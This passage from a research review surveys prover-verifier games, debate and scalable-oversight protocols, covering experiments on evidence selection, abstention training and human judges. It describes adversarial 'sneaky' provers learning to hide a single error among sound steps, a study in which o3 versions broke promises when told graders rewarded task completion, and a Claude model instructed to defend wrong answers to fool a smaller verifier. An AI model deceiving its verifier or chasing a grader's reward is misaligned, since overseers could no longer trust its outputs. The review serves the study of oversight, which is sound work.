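In the text datasets, the prover shows about 10% of the words. Liu and colleagues measured how well these words matched the ones people had highlighted. The F1 score in the table is high only if most of the shown words were highlighted and most of the highlighted words were shown. In the two graph datasets, the prover shows some of a graph's points, and the researchers know which points determine the class.

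| Dataset | Ordinary training | With the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer: aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer: palate | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotels: location | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotels: service | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotels: cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 |
| Graphs: BA2Motifs | 36.4 | 40.0 |
| Graphs: GOODMotif | 43.2 | 44.6 |

The attacker also raised scores when the prover showed 20% or 30% of the words in beer reviews, and when Liu and colleagues added it to FR, an earlier defense in which the prover and verifier share part of their network. The verifier's accuracy is a poor measure of how well the prover selects words. On hotel service, for example, the verifier was right 97.5% of the time with ordinary training and 97.0% with the attacker, while the F1 score rose by almost 14 points.

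Each text result comes from one training run, so the consistency across datasets is more convincing than any single figure. The graph results are averages of five runs, and their gains are no larger than the typical variation between runs. A stronger language network didn't improve the highlights. When Liu and colleagues replaced the small recurrent network in FR with BERT, a pretrained language model, the attacker still raised the F1 score for beer appearance, from 26.4 to 33.6, but both scores were well below those with the smaller network, which rose from 50.8 to 57.7.

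### What each test can miss

Agreement with human highlights is a weaker test than it appears. The highlights on beer reviews cover whole sentences, so a period from the right sentence counts as a correct word. The highlighted reviews are also nearly all positive. For the appearance aspect, the set used by Chang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues has 923 positive reviews and 13 negative ones. A prover that showed the right sentence for every positive review and a single comma for every negative one would encode the class perfectly and still score well.

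The result of the leftover test depends on which classifier makes the predictions. A common version, comprehensiveness, measures how much the original classifier's confidence falls when the shown words are removed. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper that recognizes such edited texts and lowers the classifier's confidence on them. The predictions and explanations for full film reviews stayed the same, but the score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 scored by the best real explanation method they tried. Training a separate classifier on the leftover words, as in the 2019 beer experiments, prevents this trick.

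Each test can also penalize honest evidence:

| Test | Encoding it can miss | Honest evidence it can penalize |
|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | Uninformative words from a marked sentence | Good evidence that the annotators did not mark |
| Accuracy from leftover words | The code in the four short film reviews, which leaves nothing useful behind | One of several phrases that would each settle the class |
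| Accuracy of a random-mask verifier | Words that lean only slightly toward the class | Combinations of words that the verifier has not learned to read |
| Attack success | Features bunched into a few inputs of the other class | Praise that also occurs in some negative reviews |

Random-mask verifiers and attacks complement each other. In the fish and fruit dataset, the adversary rarely succeeds, but a random-mask verifier gives even odds when it sees a fish. For the word that comes from a positive review in 60% of cases, the random-mask verifier is always right, but an attacker can show the same word from negative reviews.

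Some codes would pass both tests. Suppose each fish appears alone in three images of class A, all six fish appear together in two images of class B, and the fruits follow the same pattern with the classes swapped. Completeness and soundness are then both 0.9, and a random-mask verifier also classifies 90% of the images correctly. But only three of the five images containing a given fish belong to class A, so the fish's precision is 0.6. The random-mask verifier's confidence would also be 60%, which is a good reason to report confidence alongside accuracy.

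## Experiments with language models as provers

In the experiments on reviews, the prover chose words from a text and the verifier chose between two classes. Answering questions from documents has a similar structure, except that the answer can be any string of words. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents related to a question, and a language model reads them and writes an answer. Ordinary training rewards a right answer whether the model found it in the document, remembered it from earlier training or guessed it from a passage that only looked relevant.

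### Documents with the evidence removed

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth et al., 2025) turns this setting into a Merlin-Arthur game with the language model as the verifier. The model receives a question and one of three versions of a document: the original, one cut by a cooperative prover, or one cut by an adversarial prover. It isn't told which version it has, and it can either answer the question or abstain by writing "Reject".

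As in the theory, the provers can hide text but can't add any. In *Bounding Hallucinations*, a later post for the company Aleph Alpha, Parcalabescu gives the example of a contract that requires buyers to report defects in writing and within ten working days. A buyer has reported a defect by signed letter after 15 working days, and the model is asked whether the notice was in time. The cooperative prover keeps the ten-day clause. The adversarial prover hides it and leaves the clause about writing, which the letter satisfies, so a careless model answers "yes". A careful model notices that the remaining text sets no deadline and abstains.

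Both provers use an algorithm called AtMan rather than a trained network. AtMan hides one sentence at a time and records how the verifier's probabilities change. The cooperative prover then hides the 60% of sentences whose removal leaves the right answer most likely, and the adversary hides the 60% whose removal makes a wrong answer most likely. A document of 40 sentences has over a trillion possible selections, but this method needs only 40 trials. The algorithm blocks the verifier's attention to the hidden sentences instead of deleting them, so no placeholder appears in the text.

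The verifier's loss is a weighted sum of its errors on the three versions:

- **Original document (weight 0.25):** the target is the right answer.
- **Cooperative prover's version (0.5):** the target is the right answer.
- **Adversary's version (0.25):** the right answer and "Reject" are both targets, with equal weight.

The adversary's version has two targets because the adversary sometimes fails to hide all the evidence. If "Reject" were the only target, the model could learn to abstain whenever any text was missing. The method needs questions with known answers, but nobody has to label unanswerable questions, because the adversary produces them.

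### The Explained Information Fraction

To turn completeness and soundness into a score, Deiseroth and colleagues start from the lower bound of Wäldchen and colleagues. They set κ, α and the class imbalance to 1, which leaves

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − ε_s / (1 − ε_c + ε_s).

If completeness and soundness are both 0.9, precision is at least 0.8, and the features carry at least 0.28 bits about the class. The *Explained Information Fraction*, or EIF, divides this guaranteed information by the information in the model's ordinary answers, which they estimate from its accuracy C:

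EIF = (1 − H_b(precision bound)) / (1 − H_b(C)).

At an accuracy of 90%, the ordinary answers carry 0.53 bits, so the EIF is 0.52. Parcalabescu points out that this ratio favors less accurate models, because their smaller denominator gives them a higher score for the same evidence, and the "fraction" can exceed 1. The experiments therefore use a conditional version, which counts only questions the model answers correctly from the original document and sets the denominator to one bit. For a model with an accuracy of 57%, this score leaves out 43% of the questions.

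The researchers trained three small models on three collections of questions, for 200 steps each. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the game for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. The last column gives the formula's value for the completeness and soundness in the same row.

| Questions | Training | Completeness | Soundness | EIF reported | EIF from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
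| SQuAD2.0 | Ordinary | 99% | 84% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Game | 99% | 96% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary | 98% | 26% | 0 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | Game | 90% | 90% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| TriviaQA | Ordinary | 99% | 91% | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| TriviaQA | Game | 99% | 91% | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The clearest improvement is on HotpotQA, where every question has an answer in its document. Ordinary training on such questions teaches a model to answer every time, despite an instruction in the prompt to write "Reject" when the document doesn't contain the answer. Soundness rose just as much for the other two models, from 28% and 24% to 92%. The game reduced completeness somewhat on HotpotQA, but accuracy on the original documents stayed within three points of ordinary training in all nine comparisons.

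The reported EIFs are harder to interpret. On TriviaQA, the two versions of the model have the same completeness and soundness, yet one's EIF is almost ten times the other's. Rounding can't account for this. For another model, Qwen3-4B, the game lowered soundness on TriviaQA from 92% to 85% and raised completeness from 98% to 100%. The formula gives a fall in EIF from 0.55 to 0.44, but the paper reports a rise from 0.17 to 0.55. The completeness and soundness figures are therefore a better guide to what the training achieved, and they show no clear benefit on TriviaQA.

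The researchers also reused the cut documents to train the search program, with the cooperative prover's versions as good matches and the adversary's as bad ones. After this training, the program put the right document at the top of its results 2 to 11 percentage points more often. They had weakened the program beforehand because it otherwise had little room to improve.

### What the score assumes

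Setting κ and α to 1 is a much stronger assumption than bounding them by constants, as Wäldchen and colleagues do. Deiseroth and colleagues argue that heavily bunched features should be negligible in ordinary documents, and that the two provers are about equally strong because they use the same search, but they don't measure κ or α. With completeness and soundness of 0.9, the guarantee is 0.28 bits if κ/α is 1, 0.14 bits if it is 2, and almost nothing if it is 5.

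The search can also miss evidence that appears more than once. If a contract mentions the ten-day deadline twice, hiding either sentence alone changes nothing, so both look unimportant. The adversary may leave both in place, which makes the verifier look sounder than it is. Parcalabescu reports that the algorithm's selections closely match those from an exhaustive search, which is good evidence for documents short enough to search exhaustively.

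A weak adversary makes the score too optimistic, contrary to the same post's claim that it can only make the score too pessimistic. If the adversary finds only half of the verifier's failures, a true ε_s of 0.1 appears to be 0.05, and the score rises from 0.28 to 0.38. Setting α to 1 leaves out the correction for this. A weak cooperative prover does make the score too pessimistic, because it lowers completeness.

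The theorem also needs two classes of inputs. The paper treats the right answer as one class and everything else the model might write as the other. But each question has its own right answer, so a collection of questions doesn't divide into two groups like the photographs of boats and islands, and it's unclear what the precision of a sentence would be. The EIF seems more useful as a summary of completeness and soundness than as a literal number of bits.

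Unlike the verifiers in the digit experiments, a language model may already know the answer. The paper's definition of soundness counts a right answer as a success even when the document no longer supports it, so the score can credit the document for an answer the model remembered. Before training, the probability of the right answer on SQuAD2.0 rose again when the adversary hid nearly all of the text, apparently because the models answered from memory, but this rise disappeared after training. Parcalabescu's stricter definition requires the model to abstain on the adversary's version. This removes the credit for memory but penalizes a model that correctly uses evidence the adversary failed to hide.

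In August 2026, the company tested a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 questions about whether a German pipeline project met various legal conditions. It had trained the model with the game, but on different material. Of the 100 questions, 22 couldn't be answered from the case file. The model abstained on 20 of these, compared with 11 for the same model after ordinary training and 16 for the best of four commercial systems. It gave five wrong verdicts in total, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave 15. But Opus 4.8 had the highest overall accuracy, so the company's model must have abstained on at least ten questions that could be answered from the file. The test was small, and each system answered each question only once.

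### When the prover writes the evidence

The adversary in the contract example can hide the ten-day clause, but it can't insert one that allows 20 days. A language model that writes its own evidence can insert such a clause, so the constraint that the earlier theorems depend on no longer holds. If a prover can write the same sentence about any input, the sentence doesn't narrow down what the input might be.

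The verifier therefore has to see the whole problem and check the prover's text against it. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. One misleading solution states that 5 × 9 = 36, which a verifier can reject by arithmetic alone. Another calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and concludes that the father is 75. The arithmetic there is correct, so the verifier needs the problem to see that the 5 in Shawna's age should have been a 3.

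Completeness and soundness now concern whole solutions. In a complete pair, a cooperative prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. A sound verifier rejects every incorrect solution that an adversarial prover can write. The verifier may now see the whole input, but checking a solution must be easier for it than producing one.

### Training solutions that a small model can check

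Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tested a prover-verifier game at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They call a solution legible if its reader can reliably tell whether it is right. They added 100,000 synthetic problems to GSM, a collection of school mathematics problems, then trained the prover on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

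Training went in rounds, and the verifier trained first in each. It learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem, using solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trained by reinforcement learning, with a prompt that told it to be either "helpful" (the cooperative prover) or "sneaky" (the adversarial one). Both players restarted from their original weights in every round, so only the verifier's collection of examples carried over, including the tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers.

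To calculate the prover's reward, the researchers compared several solutions to the same problem and subtracted the average verifier score:

- **Below-average score:** the reward is −1, whether the solution is right or wrong.
- **Above-average score, correctness fits the role:** the reward is the amount above average.
- **Above-average score, correctness doesn't fit the role:** the reward is minus that amount.

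A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is incorrect. The grader checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by a faulty argument still counts as correct.

This reward puts being convincing first. The researchers also tried one that put correctness first, but it worked less well. Their explanation resembles the encoding problem. The helpful prover's solutions are mostly right and the sneaky prover's are mostly wrong, so if the two write in different styles, the verifier can predict correctness from style without checking the mathematics. To test for this, they trained a very small classifier to tell which role wrote a solution. In the first round of the main experiment, the classifier eventually separated the roles almost perfectly, but in the last round it did little better than chance. With the alternative reward, the roles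 stayed easy to separate throughout.

As the rounds went on, the adversary needed more training to fool the verifier. The researchers confirmed this with new adversaries that shared no weights with the helpful prover. After the initial round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three kinds of attack for the full 8,000 steps the researchers ran them. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three until round 4. The researchers acknowledge that these results cover only the attacks they tried.

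The results depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive text. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suggest that a prover of the same size can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

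The prover was less accurate when trained to be legible, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports 60% accuracy with the game and 80% when training rewarded only correct answers. OpenAI says the game achieved half of the possible improvement, which implies that the prover started at about 40%.

### Raters with 45 seconds

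Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. They asked 75 paid raters to judge solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. The raters saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and didn't learn whether their judgments were correct. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments, after excluding four raters who did no better than chance. They also left out problems on which a prover's solutions were all right or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round.

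| Training | Accuracy of the prover | How well people judged its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | About 40% | Well |
| Correct answers only | About 80% | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Prover-verifier game, last round | About 60% | As well as for the starting model |

Training for correct answers alone led the prover to solve each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. Readers had only 45 seconds, so the extra length could account for some of the errors. An earlier, less accurate version of this prover might have been a fairer comparison, but the researchers knew of no principled way to decide when to stop training.

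During the game, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the last round they did as well as they had with the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, but no better. The game therefore made the prover more accurate without a lasting loss of legibility.

The main study tested people on the helpful prover's own mistakes, so it doesn't show how well they resist solutions written to deceive them. The only evidence on that comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten raters with a one-minute limit became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions from round to round. They worked through the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue might explain the decline, or practice might have hidden a larger one.

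When GPT-4 scored short portions of the sneaky solutions, the average score rose over the rounds, but the lowest score in each solution stayed very low. The adversary was learning to put one error among otherwise sound steps. This is good for training a verifier, but the game also produces a model skilled at writing subtly wrong solutions.

Training also needed the correct answer to every problem. The researchers hoped that legibility would carry over to subjects without known answers, but they tested it only on school mathematics.

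### One model solves and another explains

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model might avoid the loss of accuracy if it didn't have to find the answer and explain it in the same text. In February 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* tested this idea. A solver first learns to get the right answer however works best, and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it, without changing the answer. An adversarial translator receives the correct answer and tries to write a convincing solution that reaches a different one.

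The solver and translators were versions of Llama-2-7B-chat, and the verifier was the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The researchers used 16,000 school mathematics problems, half for the verifier and half for the other players, and sampled 16 solutions to each from the solver. They ran two rounds of the game. The accuracies on 1,024 test problems were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat before training | 9.6% |
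| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in the 2024 game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which explains why their accuracy was nearly identical. It could have scored as well by copying each solution word for word. But its solutions generally became shorter and more structured, and the adversary took longer to fool the verifier in the second round, which suggests the translator did more than copy. The researchers didn't test whether people could judge the solutions more accurately.

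The comparison with the single prover probably overstates the benefit of separating the two jobs. That prover had to write its proof immediately, while the translator could read a complete solution first. The researchers acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of the single prover's low score. Letting the single prover reason privately before writing its proof would test this.

A faithful translator also has to keep the solver's wrong answers, which make up 43% of the total. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator is rewarded more for making those answers convincing, so it sometimes acts as a second adversary. In training, however, a translation of a wrong answer is penalized if it scores above average with the verifier, and the penalty grows the more convincing it is. This seems sensible, but the theorem about faithful and checkable translators therefore describes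 a slightly different game from the one the researchers trained.

### Untrained models that question each other

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) used existing models without further training. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five short claims. The verifier can accept the argument, reject it, or challenge the claim it finds least convincing. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer. In most versions, the exchange ends in rejection if the verifier hasn't decided after 12 turns.

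The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. All other answers could go to a stronger model or a person. The researchers tested the system on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Share accepted unchanged | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy of the rest |
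|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA | The same, with at least one challenge | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
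| Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

The accuracy of accepted answers depends heavily on how good the prover was. 97.3% of Gemini's accepted answers were correct, but so were 90.7% of the answers its verifier didn't accept. It is also useful to count the wrong answers that were accepted. In the first row, the verifier accepted 24 of the prover's 46 wrong final answers. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 2 of GPT-5.4's 44 wrong answers, but it also failed to accept 71 of the 154 correct ones.

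On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers that Haiku accepted were less accurate than the rest. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. They describe such a reversal as a warning that the questions are too hard for the verifier, and say that users can get this warning without the correct answers. But calculating the two accuracies requires the correct answers, so a user with new questions wouldn't see the reversal.

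A simpler method did at least as well with Sonnet on GPQA. The researchers asked the model each question eight times and accepted its answer only when all eight agreed. This happened for 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct. The version of the dialogue that required a challenge accepted fewer answers with slightly lower accuracy, though it used about six model calls per question instead of eight. The two methods made partly different mistakes. Both accepted an answer for 107 of the 198 questions, and 96.3% of those answers were correct.

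The models weren't trained together, so they couldn't have learned a private code. But the experiment didn't include an adversary. The prover always defended the answer it judged best, and the researchers warn that a prover trying to win the verifier's approval could defeat the method.

There is evidence that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe a grader rewards, and a verifier whose score serves as the prover's reward is a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents with opposite accounts of what the model's grader rewards, then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. A late version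 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The increase in sensitivity was stronger on some tasks than on others, and the study didn't involve a prover-verifier game.

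## People and fixed programs as verifiers

A verifier that trains alongside its prover can learn a private code. People who judge a few dozen questions have little chance to learn one, and a fixed program can't learn one at all. But real evidence can mislead people, and a program can check only what someone has managed to define.

### One genuine sentence

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (2019), Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues measured how much a single quotation can influence a reader. They used two collections of questions from English exams for Chinese students. RACE has written passages and four possible answers to each question, and DREAM has dialogues and three answers. For each answer, right or wrong, a program picked the sentence from the passage that should most increase a question-answering model's confidence in that answer. Workers on Amazon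 Mechanical Turk then saw the question, the answers and that one sentence, but not the passage. The programs could only copy sentences from the passage, so every quotation was genuine.

The table gives the results for the selection method that persuaded people most often on each collection.

| People chose | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer, with no sentence shown | 52.5% | 43.3% |
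| The right answer, with a sentence supporting it | 74.6% | 79.4% |
| A particular wrong answer, with no sentence shown | 15.8% | 28.4% |
| A particular wrong answer, with a sentence supporting it | 31.1% | 38.7% |

True answers were easier to support than false ones, as advocates of debate hope. But on RACE, one real sentence nearly doubled how often people chose a given wrong answer.

In another test, each answer had its own advocate, and people saw all the advocates' sentences together.

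| Text shown | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Sentences most similar to the question | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| Sentences that people picked without favoring an answer | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| One sentence from each advocate, across eight selection methods | 65.7–73.2% | 70.0–83.8% |
| The full passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |

Perez and colleagues emphasize that people kept about 90% of their accuracy while reading about a fifth of the text. But competition between advocates did no better than neutral selection on RACE. Its small lead on DREAM depends on taking the best of eight methods, which were tested on only 100 questions.

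Several advocates seem better than one unreliable advocate. The paper doesn't report how often people were right when the only sentence they saw supported a wrong answer. If the other answers kept their usual proportions, people would be right about 43% of the time in such cases on RACE. They would then be right about 59% of the time overall with a single advocate assigned the right answer in half the cases, compared with 71.6% when the same method picks a sentence for every answer.

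### Why a genuine quotation can mislead

In one DREAM dialogue, two people talk about how life might change over the next 50 years. The question is what they are talking about, and the answer choices are computers in the future, people's imagination, and possible changes in the future. For each choice, the program found a sentence from the dialogue that made a BERT model more than 99% confident in that choice, though only the last one is correct.

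A longer text gives a dishonest advocate more to choose from. Suppose each sentence independently has a 5% chance of seeming to support a certain wrong answer. An 18-sentence passage then has a 60% chance of containing at least one such sentence, and a 100-sentence passage has a 99.4% chance. A reader who treats the advocate's quotation as a typical sample of the text will give it too much weight.

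*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a different problem, in which the same quotation fits both answers equally well. In a science-fiction story, an alien ship is carrying captured humans, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both advocates quote the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The wrong answer fails because the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that. Honest players in the pixel debate had the same difficulty when they could not reveal a blank pixel.

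### Arguments for both sides

The judges in that study had limited time to look at the story, as did those in an earlier experiment by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. In the earlier experiment, 194 Mechanical Turk workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers about a story of roughly 5,000 words. One group saw only the story, a second also saw quotations for each answer, and a third saw the story, the quotations and a short argument for each answer. Hired writers produced the arguments and earned a bonus whenever a worker chose their answer. Workers could click a quotation to see its place in the story, so a fake one would have been obvious.

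Workers were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with only the story. The arguments didn't help. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of workers said they mistrusted the arguments, and those who reported reading them did no better than those who reported ignoring them. The writers worked independently, so neither side pointed out flaws in the other's case.

The two-turn study added rebuttals. It used 16 judges, selected from 32 for their performance in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. They could also abstain. The incentives at first favored abstaining when a judge was less than 60% sure, and later when a judge was less than 75% sure. These are the results after the second round:

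| Judges saw | Abstain if less than | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| The same, with arguments and rebuttals | 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Story and quotations | 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| The same, with arguments and rebuttals | 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference. The incentive to abstain had a larger effect. Among judges who saw arguments, it cut wrong answers by about a third but also reduced the number of right ones. Like a Merlin-Arthur verifier, these judges could gain soundness by giving up some completeness.

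Later work has been more favorable to debate. Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single advocate argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reviews these studies and reports that, across human and language-model judges, accuracy was lower with consultancy than with debate when the advocate had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In Michael and colleagues' human experiments, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence.

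*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) helps to separate the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of rebuttal. Its judge was a language model. The accuracies were:

| The judge sees | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One advocate | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| An advocate for each side, without any exchange between them | 82.2% | 62.0% |
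| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate added nine percentage points on both sets of questions. Simply hearing a second advocate accounted for almost all of that gain on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones. One-turn debates were as useful to the judge as two-turn debates.

These findings are compatible with the earlier null results because the baselines differ. The later studies show that two opposing advocates are better than one who may be lying. Parrish and colleagues tested arguments against a much harder baseline, in which people saw genuine quotations for both sides and got a look at the story. A designer who can give people balanced quotations may therefore gain little from adding arguments, at least for questions about stories.

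### Checks that a person can carry out

The judges in these studies had to decide for themselves how much a quotation was worth. Zhang and colleagues instead work out when a person could accept a language model's claim by checking details, without seeing how the model works internally. They require:

- **A fixed claim:** it is either true or false, and neither it nor the records it refers to change during the review.
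- **Checks with known power:** each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers.
- **Reliable execution:** the person carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability, even if the model presents its answer confusingly.
- **A stopping rule set in advance:** the person rejects after any failed check and accepts only after enough passes, which must fit within the time available.

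Suppose a false claim passes a correctly executed check with probability at most q, and the person executes it correctly with probability at least c. If every mistake favors the model, the false claim passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person starts with an evidence score of 1, multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each pass, and sets it to zero after a failed check. If the claim is false, each check passes at most a fraction q̄ of the time, so the expected score never rises above 1. The score can therefore reach 20 in at most one case in 20, so a person who accepts only at a score of 20 or more will accept a false claim at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the model adapts its answers during the review.

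For a true claim, the model also has to answer adequately. If it does so with probability at least a in each round, the claim is accepted after K rounds with probability at least (ac)ᴷ. Adding rounds makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but it also gives a true claim more chances to be rejected.

The main example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap, and checks randomly chosen requirements against the original records. If only one of 100 requirements fails, a random check has a 1% chance of finding it. If the organizer carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, 332 checks must pass to keep the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%. The guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is then practically zero. Even if the organizer made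 only one mistake per 1,000 checks and the model always answered adequately, 299 checks would be necessary, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule would be only 74%.

Reading all 100 requirements twice would take fewer checks. At 90% reliability per check, both readings would miss a conflict at most 1% of the time. Random checks save work only when a false claim causes errors in many places, or when the test is designed to make a single error show up almost everywhere.

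Matrix multiplication has such a test. To check that the product of matrices A and B is C, the reviewer multiplies B by a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times the same column. This requires far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with a single direct multiplication, using assumed figures for human reliability. Direct multiplication could let through a false claim 6.2% of the time because the reviewer might make a mistake, while the five tests reduce this to 3.3%. A correct product would pass direct multiplication at least 93.8% of the time and the five tests at least 91.1% of the time. The comparison depends on the assumed figures. If direct multiplication were half as demanding, it would let through a false claim at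 most 3.4% of the time, and both methods would then meet the paper's limit of 5%.

No experiment with human participants measured these probabilities. Small checks may also be hard for reasons other than the time pressure that Kirchner and colleagues' raters faced. The paper cites a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

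Zhang and colleagues ran the test with a lying prover that Sedoc and colleagues' experiment lacked. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to the 198 GPQA questions from that experiment and instructed it to defend wrong answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, as the verifier, accepted 12 of these defenses (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defense, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. In an ordinary run, where Sonnet argued for the answer it judged best, Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong initial answers (15%) unchanged. Honest mistakes may be harder to catch because they occur on questions that are difficult for both models. The tests with a lying prover used two fixed instructions, and a prover trained to fool Haiku might succeed much more often.

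### When spot checks are enough

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives people a smaller role. The verifier is a program that occasionally asks a person for a judgment, and the aim is to need as few as possible. Debate can also achieve this, but it requires two equally capable AI systems, at least one of which tells the truth. Chen and colleagues want a guarantee that holds with a single prover, even if it lies.

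No such method can work for every task. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved this, and the reason is much the same as in the schedule example. If the answer depends on every one of a million judgments being right, the verifier has to check all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore consider tasks that are *robust*, meaning that the output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the judgments change. The basic method has three steps:

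1. The prover makes a list of all the judgments that the task requires, with its claimed answers.
2. It proves to the verifier, using an ordinary interactive proof, that these answers lead to the claimed output.
3. The verifier asks a person about a few entries chosen at random.

The output is right if at most a fraction ε of the list is false, so if the output is false, more than ε of the list must be false. With ε = 5%, a random sample of 59 entries then includes at least one false entry more than 95% of the time. With ε = 1%, this takes 299 entries. These sample sizes are the same whether the list has 10,000 entries or a billion.

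The verifier can't read the whole list, so the prover could change it after learning which entries the verifier will check. In one version, the prover first sends short checksums that limit what it can change. The number of judgments needed then grows with the number of stages in which later questions depend on earlier answers. A cryptographic version avoids these extra judgments, but its guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power. The paper also gives a method for databases encoded as a low-degree polynomial. This method needs just one query and doesn't require the task to be robust.

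Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) solve the problem without cryptography in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. After an AI model has worked out its list, the verifier saves the model's state, asks about one entry, restores the saved state, and asks about another. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first because it has no memory of the first question. The guarantee holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier needs a number of judgments proportional to 1/ε, regardless of how many stages there are.

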